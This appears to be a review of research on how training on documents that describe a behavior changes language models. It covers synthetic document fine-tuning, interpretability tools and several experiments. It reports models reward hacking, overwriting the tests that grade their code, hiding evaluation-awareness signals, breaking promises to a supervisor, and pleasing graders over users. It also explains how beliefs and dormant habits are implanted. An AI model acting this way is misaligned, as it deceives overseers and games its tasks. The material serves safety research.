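# How Descriptions in Training Documents Come to Change a Language Model's Behavior: The Internal Evidence

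## The question, and the tools for looking inside a model

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can pick up a behavior from text that only describes it. Suppose a model trains on English articles describing a chatbot called Pangolin that answers in German. Later, a user addresses the model as Pangolin and asks about the weather, and the model answers in German. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) built an experiment on this example in *Taken out of context*.

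This is odd given how developers normally produce behavior. They build a chatbot in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict how web pages, books and code continue, one word or word-fragment (a *token*) at a time. In *post-training*, the developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant until the assistant replies as they want, often with the help of a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies in place of human judges. Nobody did any post-training for Pangolin. No one rewarded a German reply, and no article contained one to copy. Training only made the model better at predicting English sentences about a chatbot, yet the model began to do what those sentences described. The question is what happened inside the model to cause this.

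A *declarative description* states what someone or something does. A *demonstration* is a training example that carries the behavior out, such as a chat reply in German. Learning from demonstrations is easy to explain, since training directly raises the probability of the reply in the example. A document meant to describe a behavior can easily demonstrate it by accident, as when an article quotes one of Pangolin's replies. Hu, Wright and colleagues therefore specify in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that their documents discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it.

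Berglund and colleagues call this ability *out-of-context reasoning*: using information learned in training to answer a prompt that does not contain it. A model could produce the same German sentence more easily if the prompt told it to answer in German, or if the training data contained this very question with its German answer. Their formal definition excludes both cases. It takes a prompt $x$ and a training document $d$ whose connection requires real understanding to see, and it counts the model $M$ as reasoning out of context if $d$ influences the output $M(x)$. This means the model would have answered differently if neither $d$ nor any other document with the same information had been in the training data. The model also must not write out intermediate steps. If the prompt names Pangolin, the model needs one step, from the name to the habit. If the prompt mentions only "Latent AI's chatbot",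 the model needs two, because it must also have learned from a different article that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include cases such as a model that trains on a function's inputs and outputs and can then describe the function in words. Here the model infers a description from examples, the reverse of the Pangolin case, and evidence about one direction may not apply to the other.

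### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Most current experiments use *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF), which further trains a model, by ordinary next-word prediction, on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method that other groups have since adapted.

The work starts with a *universe context*, several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. Unless the consequences are included, different documents will contain different answers to questions the claim leaves open, such as whether the year changes length under an inverse cube law of gravity or some mechanism preserves it.

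The researchers list key facts from the context. A language model then proposes types of document that might mention each fact (a news article, a textbook, an academic paper), comes up with specific ideas within each type, and writes the documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a pipeline with 75 document types per key fact, 40 ideas per type, and 1 to 10 documents per idea, or 3,000 to 30,000 documents per fact. (In this field, a *model organism* is a model that researchers have given a known unusual property so that they can test methods on it.) Slocum and colleagues add a last step in which a model criticizes and revises each document.

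The layers of types and ideas are meant to add variety. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the common practice as varying type, scenario and framing while keeping the target content consistent across the collection. Achieving this variety is hard. The safety lab Apollo Research reports in its working notes, *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, that it found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its synthetic data and then began putting random names into the writing prompt.

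The training itself is the plain pretraining kind, with two additions. Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag at the head of every synthetic document and *mask* it: the model sees the tag, but its errors in predicting the tag do not count. If the tag takes up the first $k$ tokens, training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{t>k} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token $x_t$ that actually comes next. Since the content always follows the tag, the model can learn to produce it when the tag is present and leave it alone otherwise. The other addition is ordinary web text, one page for every synthetic document. Both serve to keep the model from dragging the implanted fact into conversations about something else. A standard run in *Believe It or Not* uses 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web pages.

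Apollo dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web text as well, because it wanted the fact to come up during tests. So one experiment called SDF may train a model to keep a fact in the background, while another trains it to bring the fact up readily. The timing may also differ. Slocum and colleagues train a finished chat model, while other groups use the documents in *mid-training*, between pretraining and the chat stage, before developers have shaped the assistant that the description might apply to.

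Few of these runs retrain the whole network. They use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds on:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the narrow dimension of $A$ and $B$, typically 32 or 64 in this work, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a square matrix 8,192 numbers wide, rank 64 means training about 1 million numbers instead of 67 million. LoRA makes the effect of the documents easy to isolate because researchers can inspect the entire change separately or switch it off. However, an experiment with LoRA cannot show that full training, let alone pretraining, would have made the same change.

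### Looking inside

At every layer, a model computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called its *activations*. Two main kinds of computation produce them. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process information within one position in the text, and attention layers move information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Comparing activations before and after training, one form of *model diffing*, can prove that the documents changed something at a particular layer, but the raw numbers don't show what the change means.

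Researchers interpret the numbers by looking for *features*. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tends to stand for one recognizable concept, such as German text or flattery. Strong activity along that direction is evidence that the concept is present at that moment. But the label may be wrong, since people or other models assign it by looking at the texts that activate the feature, and the model may not use the feature for anything.

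A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds features in bulk. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation $h$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

with nearly all of the strengths $f_i$ at zero and $b$ a fixed offset. An SAE can turn up an active concept that nobody thought to look for. A concept's absence from the list proves much less, because the sum is approximate and the dictionary may have no entry for it.

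An *attribution graph* maps which features raised or lowered other features and the output on one prompt. The method in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* traces a "replacement model", in which more readable components stand in for the real model's MLPs. Whatever these components fail to reproduce enters the graph as error nodes. The software package *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each active feature, error node and input token on the other features and on the output. It also lets the user set a feature to a chosen value and check whether the output changes as the graph implies. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps, and later work by Kamath and colleagues added an explanation of the attention patterns. Checking a graph by changing features is important because the graph alone is a testable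 hypothesis about how one answer came about, and cannot prove that the original model works that way or that the same route applies to the next prompt.

Unlike an SAE, a *probe* tests for a distinction that the researcher picks in advance. It is a simple classifier trained on labeled activations. *What happens when you train models on false facts* explains that a probe for true and false statements finds a direction that separates the two. A successful probe shows that the activations contain a distinction, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something other than the distinction it was meant to test. Slocum and colleagues warn, for example, that a probe could separate implanted claims from genuine ones merely because synthetic documents use somewhat different words.

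In *steering*, the researcher adds a direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs, $h \to h + cv$, or removes it, and observes how the output changes. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* applies this method to character traits. If the behavior changes with $c$, the direction can cause the behavior, though the model may ordinarily produce it in another way. The direction can also still be mislabeled. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that its steering vector, built to capture a model's preferences, captures obedience to the persona prompt instead.

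### Four candidate mechanisms

Researchers have no agreed list of the ways training documents might change a model's behavior. This report groups the proposals roughly into four categories to organize the evidence, but the categories do not come from the works it cites.

The most literal account is *recall*, in which the model looks up the description when it answers. The name Pangolin triggers the statement about German, and the model follows it much as it would follow an instruction in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues explain their task this way, as recalling two facts and then exercising a skill. If they are right, some representation of the described fact should be active before the first word of the reply. An attribution graph should show a path from the name through that fact to the output, and blocking the path should make the model answer in English again. Hints that help the model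 recall the description should make the behavior more frequent. However, Evans, in *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguishes retrieving facts one after another at answer time from combining them during training. If training has already combined "Latent AI makes Pangolin" and "Pangolin answers in German" into a single association, there will be no intermediate step to find when the model answers.

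In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) locate the change in the *assistant character*, the speaker that a chat model plays when it answers users. On their view, a pretrained model can simulate many characters, somewhat as a novelist can, and post-training refines its picture of one of them. Documents about the assistant provide more evidence about that character. The habit they describe becomes one of the character's traits, so the model doesn't need to look anything up. If this is right, the habit should appear in the assistant's replies even on subjects that no document mentions, and should appear less when the same model continues a newspaper story or plays another character. Features for the trait should be active where the assistant's turn begins. Related traits should also appear, because people who do one thing tend to do certain others.

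On this account, the model must take the extra step of connecting the description with the character it is playing. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with an example borrowed from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in the newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He does not look for the medication because he does not know that he is Brad Pitt.

A blunter possibility is a *constant shift* toward the topic. Wang and colleagues propose that LoRA training often amounts to adding one fixed vector whatever the prompt $x$ may be,

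$$h_{\text{after}}(x) \approx h_{\text{before}}(x) + v,$$

and Slocum and colleagues offer a reason why documents might have such an effect: when so many of them concern the same claim, a standing bias toward that claim helps to predict nearly all of them. The predictions are unusually sharp. The difference in activations should point the same way on any text at all, including text with no bearing on the claim. Adding $v$ to the original model should reproduce the behavior without any document training. The model should also raise the topic unasked, and do so less when the training mix includes web text. A constant shift looks like a poor fit for a conditional habit such as Pangolin's, although Wang and colleagues sketch a way around this, in which the fixed vector changes what the attention layers search for and so takes effect only when a trigger is present. A bigger reservation is that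 their tasks train on choices, distances and function outputs. Those are instances, and the step to descriptions needs evidence of its own.

The documents might also leave a *dormant association*, which has no effect until later training or a prompt activates it. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with fictitious characters who each have two habits. One character explains science in the manner of a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. The documents could link the two habits, so that later training on the harmless one also brings out the other. The model would then look normal in every test right after document training, and would show the described behavior only once fine-tuning, a prompt or steering brought out the paired habit. If the documents are responsible, the effect should be absent when a model that never saw them gets the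 same later training, and mostly absent when the later training targets a habit the documents never mention.

All four accounts could be true of one model. A single training run might shift every activation toward Pangolin, store a fact for recall and alter the assistant's character, in proportions that depend on the tag, the web text and the timing. Dormancy concerns only when an effect appears, so what lies dormant could be a stored description or a character trait. Hahm and colleagues came to their experiment partly from the hypothesis that fine-tuning selects a persona. Some observations also fit more than one account. A feature for German that is active just as the reply begins fits the recall and character accounts about equally well, and separating them takes an intervention, or a prompt for which the two accounts lead to different predictions.

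## Behavioral tests: models that act on what documents say

The first attempt at the Pangolin experiment failed. Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with one habit, and trained the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) on a single sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times. They then asked the model 100 questions under each chatbot's name and counted the replies that showed the right habit. The best run scored 6%, compared with 2% before training, and they attribute the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. One pass over the sentences gave a better score than five.

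Accuracy rose to 17% when the training documents included many rewordings of each description. ChatGPT rewrote each one in 300 ways, so that "The Pangolin AI replies in German" also appeared as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the researchers checked by hand that no version carried out the habit it described. They also added three extra chatbots, with both descriptions and example replies, so that the model might learn that descriptions predict behavior. Without rewording, this left accuracy no better than before training, but with rewording and 50 examples for each extra chatbot, the largest model reached 37% on one prompt format.

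Berglund and colleagues leave open why rewording helps, but their own work points to a likely part of the answer. A model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not become more likely to give Smith's name when completing a sentence that starts with the mayor of Icardsville. If a model can use a fact only in the word order that appeared in training, 300 rewordings may help because they state the fact in many orders.

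The average also hides large differences between habits. With rewording and the extra chatbots, the scores were:

| Chatbot | Described habit | Largest GPT-3 | Smallest GPT-3 | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 60% | 76% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 0% | 51% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% | 0% | 0% |
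| Narwhal | Names the sentiment of the input | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in the input | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Quokka's perfect score is the least informative, because the description contains the exact reply and the model can just repeat it. The Raccoon and Aardvark results are much better evidence, because the documents about them contained no examples of the task, so GPT-3 had to combine the description with a skill it already had. Pangolin, the example that later work keeps using, hardly worked under these conditions.

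The format of the prompt mattered about as much as the size of the model. The largest model's accuracy ranged from 5% to 42% across seven formats. In one format, placing a worked example before the question, showing a chatbot following its description, cut accuracy from 34% to 8%. The four sizes of GPT-3, tested on a single format, scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, from smallest to largest. Part of that increase comes from larger models being better at the tasks themselves rather than at remembering the descriptions, since small models also do worse when the description is in the prompt.

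The small models had learned the descriptions, though. When the researchers asked what a given chatbot does, in 50 wordings not used in training, even the smallest models eventually scored near the maximum. This test was lenient because the grader only looked for keywords, but the gap between recall and behavior is still large, since the smallest GPT-3 scored 10% on behavior.

Two-step descriptions, where the prompt gave only the company's name, were even harder. The best average was 9%, from LLaMA 13B. Nearly all the success came from the German task, where GPT-3 models answered most questions in German under one prompt format. That is hard to explain without out-of-context reasoning, because the prompt shared no keywords with the document about German. It also shows how erratic these scores are, since Pangolin scored zero in the easier test.

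A description can affect later training even when it rarely shows in a model's replies. Berglund and colleagues took LLaMA 7B models that had been trained on the chatbot documents and trained them further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens replies that score well. The prompt, in English, asked Pangolin for a film review. The score gave up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for German. Models trained without the Pangolin documents wrote increasingly positive reviews in English and did not learn to answer in German. Models trained with them answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and their average score was 9.16, compared with 0.95 for the others. Presumably these models occasionally replied in German early on, and that was enough for the reward to reinforce.

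### Descriptions against other evidence

In those experiments, nothing in the training data contradicted the descriptions. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested descriptions that conflicted with demonstrations. They trained Llama-2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, on dialogues in which the assistant answers questions about broken objects, starting with "Sure", and declines questions about ailing body parts, starting with "Sorry". The training data also included standalone statements that chatbots should answer questions about certain body parts that the dialogues never mentioned. The experiment tested whether the model would decline questions about these body parts, following the pattern in the dialogues, or answer them, following the statements.

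To isolate the effect of the statements, they compared a model $M$ that trained on both kinds of data with a model $D$ that trained only on the dialogues:

$$\text{shift} = s\left(\log\frac{p_M(\text{Sure})}{p_M(\text{Sorry})} - \log\frac{p_D(\text{Sure})}{p_D(\text{Sorry})}\right),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if the statement calls for an answer and $-1$ if it calls for a refusal. A positive shift means that the statement moved the model the way it should. The average over 20 runs was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 on either side. Meinke and Evans translate this into a rise from 1% to 3% in the chance of "Sure", although by the formula 0.58 takes 1% only to about 1.8%. Either way the model went on refusing, and they call the effect very weak.

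The other main task gave larger shifts. The demonstrations were short profiles of teachers, 80% of them male in European countries and 20% in African ones (or the reverse). The descriptions stated that almost all teachers in a country missing from the profiles were of the opposite sex to the one the profiles suggested. The shift was 1.46 for Llama-2 7B, enough to raise a probability of 20% to about 52%, and 0.52 for the largest GPT-3, enough to raise it to about 30%. A shift that fully reflected the description would have brought it near 90%. The trend with model size was much flatter than in the chatbot experiments. GPT-3 models from 0.4 to 175 billion parameters gave shifts of 0.31, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.52.

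Simple word-matching, in which the model learns to output "Female" after "Italy" because the words occurred together, cannot account for all of these results. Meinke and Evans tested this in several ways. When they wrote the descriptions with "women" and "men" in place of the words used in the profiles, the largest GPT-3 still shifted by 0.35. When the descriptions named only a country's big cities and the prompt named the country, they got 0.22. When they put the teacher's name before the gender, so that Llama-2 7B had to indicate the gender by choosing a first name, they got 0.87. But the shrinking numbers suggest that word-matching accounts for some of the effect, and in one variant of a weather-forecasting task, with rain in alternate years, the descriptions had no effect.

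Real training text also contains descriptions that contradict each other. Berglund and colleagues tested how a model handles such conflicts using two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting accounts of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the training data also included an unattributed description that showed which outlet was right. When asked about the other 20, GPT-3 gave TechNews's account 98% of the time if TechNews had always been right, 92% if it had been right three times in four, and 60% if the two outlets had been equally reliable. These figures measure only recall, and early attempts to make the model act on the more reliable source were inconclusive.

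*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could come to favor one source without being told to. Each training statement linked a made-up alias to a famous person, for instance "xyz" to Cleopatra, and began with one of two random strings. The training data also included questions and answers about the aliases, which always agreed with the statements that began with one string and never with those that began with the other. The researchers then trained the model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, on statements about new aliases without any questions. It later answered questions better about the new aliases whose statements began with the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent, although nothing in this last round of training rewarded it.

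One explanation is that the model remembers which string came with an alias and consults that memory when it answers. The evidence is against it. Probes on the model's activations during a question could not tell which string had introduced the alias, at least with the word order of the main experiment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found more support for a difference in the learning itself. A small training step of size $\eta$ on a definition changes the loss on a related question by roughly

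$$\Delta L_{\text{question}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{question}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{definition}},$$

so the step helps with the question to the extent that the two gradients (the directions in which each text pushes the model's weights) point the same way. They measured this agreement before the model had trained on the new definitions, and it was higher for those with the reliable string. The model was already set to learn more from them. They do not know what produces the agreement, and a fact about who "xyz" is remains some way from a habit that a model should perform.

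### Documents about the model's own conduct

Hu and colleagues used documents about Claude rather than invented chatbots, and about *reward hacking* rather than one-line tricks. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents, one (149.9 million tokens) describing a Claude that always reward hacks when it can, and the other (92.3 million tokens) describing a Claude that never does. Both sets discussed reward, training and hacking about equally often, so a difference between models trained on them should come from what the documents claim, not from their vocabulary.

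The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other and gave them office-style tasks that included a temptation, such as a request for a glowing review of a phone with known problems. The prompt included example dialogues, all of them honest. In the largest model of an internal series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents about a hacking Claude and fell to 3.5% after the others. In a separate model, Haiku, the rate went from 4.1% to 7.2% and 2.9%, respectively. The second-largest model in the series did not hack more after the documents about a hacking Claude, for reasons the researchers could not find. The smallest did not hack less after the other documents, probably because it often lost track of the task.

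The change was visible at the first checkpoint, after 16 training steps (about 14 million tokens), and most of it was in place by step 64 (about 59 million). The difference in size between the two sets therefore probably explains little. Still, 59 million tokens on one theme is a lot of text, and Hu and colleagues count the volume as a main limitation.

The models wrote private notes before they answered, and the notes changed too. In the largest model, reasoning about how to obtain reward rose from 0.5% of responses to 7.3% after the documents about a hacking Claude. It also rose, to 2.2%, after the documents about an honest Claude, probably because some of those argue that following the user's wishes is the best way to earn reward. The documents about an honest Claude still made the model hack less. These tests are looser than Berglund and colleagues' definition, which rules out written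 intermediate steps such as these notes. Some of the effect remained without notes in a check of whether the model tailors its political answers to the user's stated views.

Chat training removed much of this, but how much depended on the kind of training. After a minimal version that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on documents about a hacking Claude tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, against 0.02% for a model trained without the documents. Training closer to what a commercial model gets brought that behavior to zero or close to it, and removed nearly all the added deception. The milder effects lasted longer, and reward hacking stayed slightly raised after every kind of chat training, though in some cases the increase was too small to be sure of. The benefit of the documents about an honest Claude survived reinforcement learning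 but not training on example dialogues. Hu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserves more because the model learns from its own replies rather than from dialogues supplied from outside. They expect the usual combination of both to erase more than either did alone.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, from November 2026, aimed at a more precise behavior. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open Chinese model, on 164,470 documents (about 90 million tokens) describing the X100 models of a fictional company called Guild AI. According to the documents, an X100 model puts a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes someone is testing it.

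After the documents alone, the model could do this, but it also deliberated about it at length. The sign came up in its reasoning in 56% of responses across eight sets of test prompts. The researchers wanted a model that gave the signal without discussing it. They therefore collected responses that used the sign correctly, had another model edit the deliberation out, and trained on the result. That second stage consists of demonstrations, and the published marker rates all come after it, so they show what documents and demonstrations achieve together:

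| Prompts | No system prompt | Told it is an X100 | Also told it is being tested | Also told it is not being tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

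The original model used the sign in fewer than 1% of answers on every set. The last two columns are the best evidence that the model learned a rule about being tested and not only a reflex to exam questions, because one sentence in the system prompt changes whether it uses the sign on the same questions. When the prompt doesn't say whether a question is a test, the model relies on cruder cues. It used the sign on 72% of the prompts where the original model had remarked in its reasoning that the question looked like a test item, and on 17% of the rest. It mostly ignored hints that the person asking had a test in mind. When it had to use tools, a format very different from the demonstrations, it barely followed the rule even when the prompt stated outright that this was a test.

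### Working out which character it is

The marker model did better when the system prompt identified it as an X100. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can work out its identity from its behavior. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots: Pangolin; a version of Albatross that gives only wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which favors words that begin with a vowel. The descriptions were questions and answers in chat format, 300 for each chatbot. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies had one of these habits, and asked for its name.

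After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had no conversation to go on. The next most common name, Axolotl, came up in fewer than 1% of cases. The test gave no such result for the other two chatbots. Replies full of words that began with vowels made the model *less* likely to call itself Axolotl than it had been with no evidence. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all three chatbots.

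Axolotl did have an effect in a different test. The researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with a vowel, without naming any chatbot. A model first trained on the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while a model without that training needed all seven. During the first five rounds, the model trained on the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often than before, as if the new habit had cued the name, but this faded with further training. GPT-4o mini again showed no benefit. The result comes from one chatbot and one model, so it is suggestive at best. It does agree with Berglund and colleagues' film-review results, where a description also made a habit easier to train.

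### One output, several mechanisms

When GPT-3 answers as Raccoon with the opposite of an adjective, it could be recalling the description or using a direct association formed in training, and either would produce the same word. Meinke and Evans raise this question about their own results. The model may recall the statement about Italian teachers when it writes a profile, or the inference may have already happened during training and changed what the model associates with "Italy". Their checks against word-matching do not settle this, because a model could connect Milan to Italy either during training or when writing the profile. The reliability experiments suggest that how firmly a statement takes hold is decided during training, but they do not show what happens when the model later uses it.

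The reward-hacking results are even more open to interpretation, since either recall or a changed assistant character would produce them. A fixed shift toward the topic of reward would explain why both sets of documents made the model reason about reward more often, but not why hacking rose after one set and fell after the other, so the claims themselves must have had some effect. A single fixed shift could still have moved the model toward both the topic and the claim.

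Better questions can somewhat narrow down the possible mechanisms behind a behavior. Imran and colleagues propose two for their Pangolin result. The model might first infer "this speaker answers in German" and then look up who has that habit. Or training might have placed the name and the habit so close together in the model's internal representations that German text activates both. They point out that only a model that reasons in steps should be able to identify which chatbot would *not* have written the replies. They did not run that test, and even a correct answer would not show where in the network the steps take place. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the model or its training, for instance by leaving out one training stage at a time, as was done with a model taught about the biases of reward models.

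Failures are also hard to interpret. A score near zero may mean that the documents left no trace, that the model stored the description but does not apply it, or that the test used the wrong prompt. LLaMA 7B's scores suggested that it had learned little about Pangolin, yet what it had learned determined the outcome of the later reinforcement learning. Hahm and colleagues report similarly dormant habits.

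## Tests that separate recalling a description from acting on it

The smallest GPT-3 model in Berglund and colleagues' tests could nearly always say what a fictional chatbot did, yet it behaved that way only 10% of the time. Later models show the same gap between recalling a description and acting on it. One later model could list 52 fictional biases of reward models but didn't exploit them, and some described habits appear in 0% of replies right after document training. The gap can be measured as $r - a$, where $r$ is the share of direct questions about a description that a model answers correctly, and $a$ is the share of suitable occasions on which it does what the description implies.

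Both numbers can be misleading. Some of $a$ is behavior the model would have shown without training on the description, so a good experiment also needs a model trained on the opposite description. A low $a$ may only mean that the task is too hard, so it helps to test the same model with the description in its prompt. Even $r$, which seems to measure only memory, can depend on whom the model's answers are tailored to please.

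A model that can recall a description might still fail to act on it because it does not retrieve the description in settings unlike the training documents. In that case, better cues should help. The model might instead retrieve the description but have no reason to act on it, much as a person can know a restaurant's dress code without planning to eat there. Better cues should then do little, but the same documents should affect models with different aims differently. Or another habit might outweigh the description, in which case the documents should change behavior only where the model has no settled habit.

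### Bringing the description to mind

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a gap between recalling a description and acting on it while measuring how far a model does what it believes its *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers in reinforcement learning. Their documents describe, for instance, an OpenAI grader that gives higher marks to Python code with single quotes. The documents never show or mention a model writing such code. If they did, the model could imitate that behavior, and a change in its coding style would not be evidence of its attitude to graders.

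This test is more demanding than Pangolin's, where the description "Pangolin answers in German" states the behavior of the character the model is playing. "The grader prefers single quotes" describes only the grader, so a model has a reason to switch to single quotes only if it is inclined to please graders.

In early experiments, the models reliably stated the implanted preference when asked directly, but often ignored it when they wrote code. Højmark and colleagues therefore left out the tag and the web text, which make models less likely to bring up implanted facts. Even then, the models rarely brought up the preferences on some tasks.

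Apollo's working notes, *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, call this a saliency problem and list other remedies, such as writing documents closer to the test. A model refactoring a TypeScript program may not recall a general document about EU regulators preferring defensive programming, but it might recall one about EU rules for refactoring TypeScript. Pasting the test's prompts in front of the training documents worked best, although it made some models write like web pages and damaged them as assistants. Three passes over a smaller set of documents also often beat one pass over a larger set, for the same total number of training tokens. These are practitioners' impressions, not controlled results, but they suggest that retrieval is part of the problem, because most of the remedies change the cue for recalling the claim without changing the claim itself.

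A cleaner comparison puts the same information either in the prompt or in the training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. One of their datasets describes fictional celebrities, and for some of them the name always comes before the description ("Daphne Barrington" is the director of a certain film). The test gives the description of one of these celebrities and asks for the name. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost always wrong when it had been trained on the dataset instead.

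The training data contained the facts, but in a form that the model could not use in reverse. Lampinen and colleagues largely fixed this by giving a language model the training data in its prompt, having it write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and adding these to the training set. The added text only made explicit what the original data implied. On a larger set of made-up facts, training with it often worked better than putting the original documents in the prompt. Synthetic document pipelines probably work partly for the same reason, since they spell out a claim's consequences.

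This comparison has limits. Lampinen and colleagues tested one model with multiple-choice questions, mostly about nonsense words. The model also did better than chance on reversals after ordinary training when the facts belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge. For example, a model that has never seen "eagles are a type of bird" may still infer it from "birds include eagles", with some help from "eagles have wings".

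### Having a reason to act

To test whether motive matters, one can give the same documents to models with different aims. Højmark and colleagues took gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained three versions of it on demonstrations of pleasing the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. They then trained two copies of each version on conflicting claims. In one copy's documents the grader prefers a certain feature of the code and another authority prefers its opposite, and in the other copy's documents they swap. If the feature appears in a share $p$ of the first copy's programs and a share $q$ of the second's, the measure is the difference in log-odds,

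$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

and a positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Each copy saw about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens.

On short Python tasks, each version followed the preferences of the authority it had learned to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version used list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list) 81 percentage points more often when the grader liked them and users did not than when the preferences were reversed. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing lean toward the grader.

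The documents need to give the authorities conflicting preferences because models infer preferences that the documents leave open. In a preliminary experiment, the leadership-pleasing version read only that EU law prefers list comprehensions. It inferred that OpenAI's leadership must want to comply with EU law, a motive the documents had not supplied, and it adopted list comprehensions.

Researchers applied the same method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, while others described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

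| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before document training, so the documents mostly made the model keep promises in one condition and did not teach it to break them in the other. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, perhaps because they all made honesty more prominent.

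Better memory for the documents does not seem to explain the late checkpoint's result. In tests of the coding-style claims, every checkpoint answered direct questions about the grader's preference almost perfectly ($r$), while the pull toward the grader ($a$) grew over the run. Training on reward hacking similarly strengthened the pull in gpt-oss-120b, where the average shift toward the grader's preference on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points with the same documents. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Disbelief seems unlikely to explain the weaker effects, since a scan of about 80,000 responses found only one written doubt about the implanted claims.

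Motive also affects the memory test. After training on documents about EU law and OpenAI's leadership, the leadership-pleasing version answered 99% of questions about the leadership's preference correctly. On EU law it managed 31%, and Højmark and colleagues sorted the answers by what went wrong:

| Answer to a question about EU law's preference | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 31% |
| Swapped the two authorities' preferences | 33% |
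| Recalled both, then answered to please the leadership | 18% |
| Answered only about the leadership | 11% |
| Recalled both, then chose on the merits of the coding style | 5% |
| Other | 2% |

When Højmark and colleagues removed the documents about the leadership and trained again on the same documents about EU law, recall rose to 100%. They conclude that the model had learned the fact and that its aims distorted the answers. This is hard to dispute for the 18% that recalled both preferences. The swapped answers are less clear, because two sets of similar documents with opposite claims could interfere with each other in any model. But interference alone would not explain why nearly all the errors went in the same direction. A low recall score does not prove that the documents failed to teach the fact.

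### When an older habit wins

In Lampinen and colleagues' test, the trained model scored near zero on reversed celebrity facts. It was choosing among four names, so if it had only lacked a memory of the facts, it would have guessed and scored about 25%. It did much worse because it always preferred names that had followed a description in training, whatever the question.

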